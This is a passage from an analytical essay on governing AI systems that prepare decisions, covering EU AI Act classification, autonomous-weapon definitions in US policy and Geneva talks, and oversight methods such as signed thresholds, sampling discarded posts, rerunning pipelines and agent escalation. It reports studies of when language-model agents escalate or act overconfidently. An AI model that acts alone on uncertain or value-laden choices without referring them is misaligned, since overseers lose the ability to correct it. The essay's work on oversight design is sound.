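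CV screening has similar borderline cases. A tool that scores applicants on their likely performance is easy to classify, since it profiles them. A tool that copies dates and job titles into a table looks procedural, but its design can affect which applicants the recruiter considers. Suppose the table has a column for years of experience, and one applicant has worked for ten years, four of them half-time. She has ten years of experience if the tool counts calendar years, or eight if it counts full-time equivalents. If the recruiter removes everyone with fewer than nine, whoever designed that column has determined whether he considers her.

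"Searching" is harder to defend as a harmless task. The Act's preamble lists it as an example of preparatory file handling, along with indexing, text and speech processing, and linking data to other sources. An exact search, such as one that lists every file with a given passport number by date, is usually harmless. But many search tools rank results by relevance, and people tend to read the first few. An asylum officer who searches 300 reports for conditions in an applicant's home district might read the top ten and miss the only report of recent attacks on the applicant's minority, which is ranked twelfth. If ranking documents isn't exempt, ranking them in response to a query probably shouldn't be either.

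Like a filter, a search can miss documents, and the officer will have no sign that any are missing. He has more control than he would with an automatic ranking, because he chose the query and can try another. Still, "searching" covers such different tools that calling a tool a search doesn't establish whether it is exempt.

Providers apply these distinctions to their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. Classification depends on the use the provider intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, the system will count as high-risk where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This could well include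 some AI agents. An employer who repurposes a tool for screening can also take on the provider's duties.

The draft is not binding and can still be revised, and only the CJEU can give a final interpretation. The EU has postponed the rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older systems meant for public authorities, which could include those handling visa files, have until August 2030 to comply. The Commission can amend the conditions in Article 6(3), so the treatment of preparatory tasks may change without a new Act.

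### Selecting and engaging a target

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Weapons rules have developed separately, and most of them depend on the verbs "select" and "engage".

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer the weapon to its target. A weapon in this less strictly controlled category can therefore perform many of the steps that can determine an outcome, provided that an operator selects the targets. A program that only proposes targets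 isn't a weapon.

Diplomats in Geneva have used similar language in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human ...". A planner that flies a drone over a market doesn't meet this description, because choosing a route isn't identifying, selecting or engaging a target. Software that identifies and ranks targets doesn't meet it either if a person orders each strike.

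The chair restored the word "identify", which had been dropped from an earlier version, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks. A system has to be able to do all three things to meet the definition, so the extra verb can only narrow the definition or leave its scope unchanged.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the report's definition excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out determine the specific target and the timing. The US directive, by contrast, lets a semi-autonomous weapon choose when to fire. Read literally, the Geneva exclusion would not cover a loitering munition that an operator sends after a particular truck but that chooses when to dive.

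Before the report was adopted, the chair stated his understanding of the definition for the record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent. People may also choose a group of targets instead of a single one, but they must identify the group themselves, for example by picking out a particular formation. An operator who picks out three tanks on a screen has chosen the targets, but if she tells a drone to attack any tank in the valley, the drone selects them and the definition covers it.

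This rules out one evasion, in which a commander enters a broad category such as "military vehicles" and calls that selecting a target. But neither the chair's explanation nor the 2025 text sets a minimum for how closely a person must examine the targets she selects. On an ordinary reading, an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from Lavender has determined a specific target. A lawyer could argue that the officer determined nothing himself. The chair's wording gives that argument some support, but not much when the name comes from a separate database that controls no weapon.

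Some limits in the Geneva text affect navigation indirectly. The 2025 version would have states restrict an autonomous weapon to a defined perimeter and limit how long it operates. But a perimeter drawn around a whole town would still allow a flight over its market. In September, Turkey put on record its understanding that one of the agreed measures doesn't rule out autonomous functions, including navigation, within mission parameters that a human has authorised.

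### The case for a narrow definition

One practical reason for this approach is that a treaty must cover something its parties can recognise. Militaries use software for maps, weather, fuel and translation, and almost any of it can influence an attack. If a ban on unsupervised autonomous weapons also covered route planners, it would include most guided missiles, and few states that have them would sign it. Officials can inspect a weapon to establish whether it can select and fire at a target without human input, but it would be much harder for them to establish how far a commander relies on a target list.

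There is also a moral reason to separate preparation from decision. A person using a decision-support system can still call off an attack if something unexpected happens, such as a family coming into view, but nobody can if a machine completes the attack alone. Reviewers intervene less often than one would hope, but taking away their ability to intervene is a further step.

The laws of war also apply outside the definition. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. The old law is better than the new definitions in one respect, because it covers planning as well as the final decision. Staff who skip a check on old records may breach this duty even if the commander who approves the target does nothing wrong. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol,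 but much of the duty to take precautions is also customary law.

In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the wording of the Geneva definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow its scope. There is a case for protecting a definition that nearly everyone accepts after more than a decade of talks. Reopening it to add decision-support systems could also let states remove parts of it.

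### The critics' case

These arguments are good reasons for a separate rule on weapons that fire by themselves, but weaker reasons for having no comparable rule on the software that prepares an attack, which Ekelhof thinks can be just as influential.

Blanchard and Bruun compare decision-support systems with autonomous weapons in their paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and find that they share many problems. A user who passively approves a system's proposals differs mainly in formal terms from the supervisor of an autonomous weapon. In a 2025 article, the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo examine decision-support systems across the targeting cycle. They worry that these systems can undermine the human judgement the law depends on, and that this may begin well before anyone approves a strike.

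The duty to verify targets doesn't fully answer these critics. It applies to people who plan or decide on an attack, and an engineer who chose a filter's threshold two years earlier did neither. It also requires only "feasible" checks, and what is feasible depends on time and staff. An officer with 340 targets to approve in a day can say that longer checks were not feasible, even though her superiors chose the pace.

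The rest of the Geneva text contains sensible measures for preparatory steps, but they also apply only to systems within the definition. Under the 2025 version, states should reduce bias in data sets, guard against automation bias, test systems in realistic conditions, and review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. These measures would have been useful for Lavender, whose training data reportedly included civil defence workers, but a database whose names go to an officer for approval is outside the definition.

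States could extend the measures to decision-support systems without extending the prohibitions. They could agree that software for proposing targets needs testing and checks for bias, while keeping the strictest limits for weapons that attack without human involvement. This would meet the objection about banning ordinary missiles. The software would still be hard to define, since a map can also help somebody propose a target. A workable starting definition might be software that identifies, ranks or recommends particular people or objects for attack.

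### The November 2026 review conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the experts' report. The talks ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Instead, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The mandate is some progress because it is more specific than the previous one, which only covered "elements" of an instrument. According to 日本時事新聞, the experts are to meet for ten days in each of the next two years to draft a document that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Their report is due in 2028 and will recommend whether the document should become a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the elements in the September report, including its definition.

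The compromise lies between two proposals. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, and argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted the experts to negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and present a draft that year. Because the parties decide by consensus, any one of them can block an agreement, so they adopted a text that leaves both outcomes open.

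The ICRC regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Most states would have gone further. In September, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the experts' text, 70 of them parties to the treaty (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus against.

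None of these positions by itself would have brought decision-support systems into the talks. The states pushing hardest for a treaty wanted to start from the same text, which covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets. The 2025 version allows the definition to be changed later, but widening it would again need every party's consent. Rules on decision-support systems are therefore unlikely to come from this process before 2028, and states that want them sooner will have to adopt their own or agree on them elsewhere.

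### What a human approval changes

European law and the weapons rules treat a later human approval in nearly opposite ways.

| | SCHUFA judgment | AI Act and draft guidelines | Geneva definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rule | A lender draws strongly on its score | Its provider intends it for a listed use and no exemption applies | It can identify, select and engage targets by itself |
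| Effect of a later human approval | None if the lender draws strongly on the score | None | Takes the attack outside the definition if people set the specific target and timing |
| Main evidence | What lenders do with the scores | The provider's description of the system | What the system is capable of |

Timing explains part of the difference. Lenders refuse many applications, so a court can look at how often low scores lead to refusals, but a military has to review a new weapon before using it, when there are no approvals to count. Capability is also harder to disguise than purpose, so the Geneva definition is better in this respect than the AI Act, which depends heavily on how providers describe their products.

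The European approach to human approval is better because it accounts for cases where a person has the final say but adds almost nothing to the result. Under the Geneva definition, an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who looks at it for 20 seconds count the same.

A weapons rule could borrow the SCHUFA test and treat software as selecting targets when commanders draw strongly on its proposals. Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, would very probably meet that test, but a system whose proposals staff investigate independently and often reject would not. Before deployment, a military could estimate how strongly commanders would rely on a system by planting wrong proposals in exercises.

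Systems that fall under the test could still be used, which answers the objection that it would penalise good software. If a system is right 99% of the time, officers will accept nearly everything it proposes, and will usually be right to, so the test would cover it. But SCHUFA can still calculate scores if it has a legal basis and provides the required safeguards. Similarly, a military could keep using a targeting system that its commanders rely on if it tests the system and checks it for bias, as states have already agreed it should for autonomous weapons.

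## Oversight of settings and discarded cases

Nobody can approve 10,000 filtering decisions a day, so people can instead approve the filter's settings, check a sample of the posts it discards, rerun it in a different way, or have it pass difficult choices to them.

### Approving settings

One decision about a threshold, a ranking rule or a default assumption can cover millions of cases, so someone accountable should make it openly. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, impose a similar requirement on medical laboratories, whose directors must approve, sign and date changes to test procedures. For staff who examine smear tests for signs of cervical cancer, a supervisor must also set each person's workload limit, based partly on rechecking slides that person judged negative, and reassess it at least every six months. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories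 may not use that maximum as a performance target.

A similar record for a content filter could fit on one page. It would give the threshold, how much worse that threshold treats a missed violation than a wrongly hidden post, the measured recall, the approver's name and an expiry date. For Instagram's 25% threshold in the Palestinian territories, someone at Meta would have had to sign a statement that missing a hateful comment is three times as bad as hiding a harmless one. With an expiry date, Meta would also have had to make a new decision on its "temporary" removal thresholds, which were still in place two months after the Hamas attack.

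Agents make many such choices while they work, so the choices are harder to list in advance. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and drew advice from them for software teams. A coding agent that adds a feature may also determine how long the feature keeps users' data, whether personal data ends up in logs and whether blind users can operate a new screen, but the developer who approves the change sees only code. Cheong and colleagues suggest that teams name the kinds of choice an agent must refer to a person, have it list every choice the task left open, and record who approved each change and which agent and configuration produced it.

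They add that writing an instruction in a configuration file doesn't enforce it, so teams should back it with automatic checks where they can. A check can block code that writes email addresses to a log, but it can't determine whether two years is too long to keep medical data. *Agentic Dashboards* (Lee, Kuo and Ma, 2026) makes a similar proposal for data analysis, in which designers define a "decision space" that limits what the agent may choose. Neither proposal has evidence from working teams yet.

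Approving settings takes little effort, but it misses choices that nobody recognised as choices. In the hospital case, a commander could have approved "weapons and military vehicles" as the footage filter's categories without thinking of patients. A setting's effects can also change after approval, for instance when a war fills the review queue. The approver therefore needs to know what the filter is discarding.

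### Sampling discarded posts

In the earlier example, the filter discarded 9,722 of the 10,000 posts, and 20 of those were harmful. The chance that a random sample of n discarded posts contains none of the 20 is approximately

(1 − n/9,722)^20.

For 300 posts this comes to 53%, so the reviewer would find nothing wrong in about half of such samples. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful post, she would have to check about 1,350. At a minute each, that would take more than 22 hours, almost five times what she spends on her whole queue. Even then, her estimate of the total number of harmful posts would be rough. If the sample contains three, the best estimate is 22 in total, but anything from about 6 to 60 is plausible.

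Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents also sample what it rejects. They call the share of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in that field on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence. For the 9,722 posts in the example, a margin of two percentage points is 194 posts, nearly twice the total number of harmful posts. The uncertainty is smaller when misses are rare. Here it is about 15 posts either way, which is still large compared with the 20 misses. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) recommends stating the size of the random sample instead of a margin of error.

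A supervisor is more likely to find harmful posts if she checks a larger share of those the filter nearly kept. Suppose 500 of the discarded posts scored just below the threshold, and 12 of the 20 harmful ones are among them. She checks 100 of these 500 and 200 of the other 9,222. The chance of finding none of the harmful posts falls from 53% to about 6%, although she still checks only 300 posts. To estimate the total number of harmful posts, she counts each one she finds near the threshold as 5, because she checked one in five there, and each of the others she finds as 46.

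This works only for posts the classifier was unsure about. The other eight harmful posts might be threats that it scored close to zero because they are in a dialect it barely handles. The 200 posts from the rest of the pile have only a 16% chance of including any of them, and a supervisor who sampled only near the threshold would never find one. The patients' bedding in the hospital footage would also have scored very low for weapons.

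Pinterest samples in roughly this way. Manickavasagam (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describes a system that for over a year has drawn daily samples of what users view. It favours risky and widely viewed content, then corrects for that bias. A language model labels the samples, which makes daily measurement affordable. But the system measures the share of views that go to violating content, so a threat that only 50 people read hardly affects the result. The labelling model could also miss the same violations as the filter. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, in which the company tests its labellers against a reference set labelled by experts.

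Cervical screening has a longer record, and it shows that checkers miss errors too. US laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cases judged negative, including some from high-risk patients, before they report those results. A 10% sample of the discarded posts would contain 972 posts and have an 88% chance of including a harmful one. But Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, cite evidence that rescreeners caught only 30% of the mildest abnormalities their colleagues had missed, and none of the more serious ones. If the supervisor recognised only 30% of the harmful posts in her sample, her chance of finding one would fall from 88% to 46%. Most US laboratories reported that they caught well over 95% of abnormal slides, but large blinded studies found that the figure was around 80%.

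One remedy is to test the checkers. According to *Technological advances*, a review of screening in Wales, laboratories there gave every negative slide a quick second look, and at least two laboratories hid known positives among the slides. A platform could likewise plant known threats among its discarded posts.

Another approach is to start from known harm. When a US laboratory finds a serious lesion or cancer, it must also review that patient's negative slides from the previous five years. A table of studies from the CDC, the US public health agency, suggests this is worthwhile. Rescreening 3,962 smears, some random and some from high-risk patients, found errors in 0.28%. Among 80 negative smears from patients who later had a serious lesion or cancer, 7.5% showed a lesion when reexamined. The studies may have defined errors differently, but the gap is very large. Platforms could similarly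 look up the score their filter gave to each threat that police later investigate. Hindsight can distort such reviews, so the Polish audit in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* mixed in randomly chosen slides to keep its experts from knowing which ones had preceded a cancer. This approach also misses errors whose harm never comes to light.

### Rerunning a subtask

Sampling finds mistakes, but it can miss choices that change outcomes without being mistakes. To deal with this, statisticians use multiverse analysis, running every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. Volunteers in the experiment on alternative paths saw a similar set of results, from nine analyses of monkey fights. Rerunning a pipeline this way can also show which cases a person should review.

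Suppose the platform also runs the equally accurate second filter from the earlier example, which misses a different 20 harmful posts. If the first filter also flagged half of the harmless posts that the second one flags, the second filter adds 119 posts to the queue, 20 of them harmful. The reviewer needs two more hours and removes 19 of those 20. The random sample of 1,350 posts took 22 hours to review and would find about three harmful posts. If both filters miss the same harmful posts, however, the second adds only harmless posts to the queue.

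Two language models may differ enough for comparing their work to be useful for oversight. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) tested several models on 30 everyday tasks and found that the values reflected in their choices differed significantly between models on 27 of the tasks. Someone planning a week of meals could ask two models for a plan and review only the parts that differ.

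A counterfactual test, such as Rickman's gender swap in care records, changes one detail that shouldn't matter and requires no second system. In a related practice, US law requires laboratories that run the same test with different methods or at several sites to compare the results twice a year.

The number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. Ten settings with three options each give 3^10 = 59,049 versions of a pipeline. Changing one setting at a time needs only 20 reruns but misses effects that appear only when several settings change together. For example, passing on more footage and hiring more analysts may each change nothing alone, because the current analysts are too busy to watch more footage and the filter withholds the footage that new analysts would watch. Reruns also repeat any error that all versions share. In Minab, every version of the targeting software would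 presumably have looked up the same outdated label.

### Escalation by the system

A system can also stop and refer a choice to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested when eight language models do this on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. The earlier rule for when an agent should ask implies that a model should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − 1/R, where a mistake is R times as bad as an interruption.

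The researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded whether they acted or escalated. GPT-5-mini acted more often than it escalated once the stated accuracy reached about 53%, and GPT-5-nano once it reached about 91%. By the formula, GPT-5-mini behaved as if a mistake were about twice as bad as an interruption, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad. A company that switched between these models would change that ratio fivefold, probably without knowing it. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that R was 4 and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87%. The ratio is therefore another setting that someone should approve.

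Without information about accuracy, the models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations tested. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) identifies confident errors as the main obstacle to this kind of escalation. Sampling near the threshold also fails on these errors, because both methods rely on the system being unsure when it is wrong.

Recognising a value-laden choice is a different ability from recognising a doubtful prediction. An agent can be certain which headphones are cheapest and never consider that the user might care about something else. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chats. The models often listed more or fewer features after these additions, but the content stayed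 much the same, with an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86 between the original and new lists, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

This is encouraging, although a model that gave the same generic list every time would also score well. The models were also told to look for moral features, whereas an agent booking a trip is working on the booking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) suggests how much this difference matters. Agents with complete information succeeded on 75 to 89% of tasks, but only on 4 to 24% when information was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. Training improved this, and newer models may do better. In the meantime, separately asking an agent at the end of a task to list the value-laden choices would use the ability that Kilov and colleagues found.

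Agents already interrupt people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. The figures also don't measure how many of these choices involved values, or how many such choices the agent made without stopping. Finding those made without stopping would require sampling the choices the agent made on its own.

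### Which subtasks come first?

One might object that if every step involves value judgments, oversight would never end. Suryana does argue that an automated car must respond to human reasons in every component, from perception to control. Somebody also has to choose which posts to sample and which alternatives to test, and those choices involve value judgments too.

But people don't need to oversee every subtask equally. They can rank subtasks by

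outcome sensitivity × harm when the outcome changes × share of that harm that nobody can undo.

Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners also care whether they can undo an agent's action, and want to review important actions without constant interruptions. The table applies the ranking to invented examples: planning strikes on 100 buildings, moderating the 10,000 posts, and having a coding agent build a clinic's booking form.

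| Subtask | Outcomes that change | Harm | Can people undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes: looking up what a building is | 1 or 2 in 100 | Dozens of deaths | No | Recheck every old record |
| Strikes: ordering attacks on isolated radar stations | 50 in 100 | Almost none | No | None |
| Posts: choosing the filter | 38 in 10,000 | Threats stay up | Only partly | Signed settings, second filter, samples |
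| Posts: matching images against a bank | A few in 10,000 | Harmless posts disappear | Mostly | Suspend an entry after several successful appeals |
| Form: choosing what to log | Every booking | Medical details may leak | No | Agent must ask; automatic check |
| Form: supporting screen readers | Bookings by blind patients | They can't book online | Yes, once someone fixes it | Agent lists the choice |
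| Form: naming variables | None | None | Yes | None |

The order of the radar strikes affects the most strike outcomes, but it needs no oversight because hitting one isolated station before another endangers no additional civilians. Oversight should start with the building lookup, even though it affects far fewer outcomes. Rechecking all 100 records at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, which is worthwhile if it saves even one school. Central Command has since added checks to Maven that address the same subtask.

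Among the posts, the filter takes priority over the image bank because a platform can restore a deleted cartoon, but a threat can do harm before anyone removes it. The bank should still have a simple automatic rule. If Meta had suspended an entry after, say, ten successful appeals, most of the 215 people who appealed over the police cartoon would probably not have needed to.

For the clinic's form, the agent should ask what to log before patients start using it, since leaked medical details can't be taken back. It can leave the question of screen reader support for its final list, provided somebody reads the list before the form goes live. Otherwise, blind patients may be the first to discover that the form doesn't work with their screen readers.

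The ranking requires value judgments too, such as how to compare a threat with a silenced author. But an organisation makes these judgments once for a whole pipeline and can publish them, and an error near the bottom of the ranking does little harm. A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how sensitive many subtasks are. Where people could die, it is safer to assume high sensitivity until somebody has measured it.

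Rankings also go out of date. Before the update that led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses, a ranking could reasonably have put yielding to buses near the bottom. Organisations therefore need to repeat the ranking after major changes and occasionally test a few randomly chosen low-ranked subtasks.
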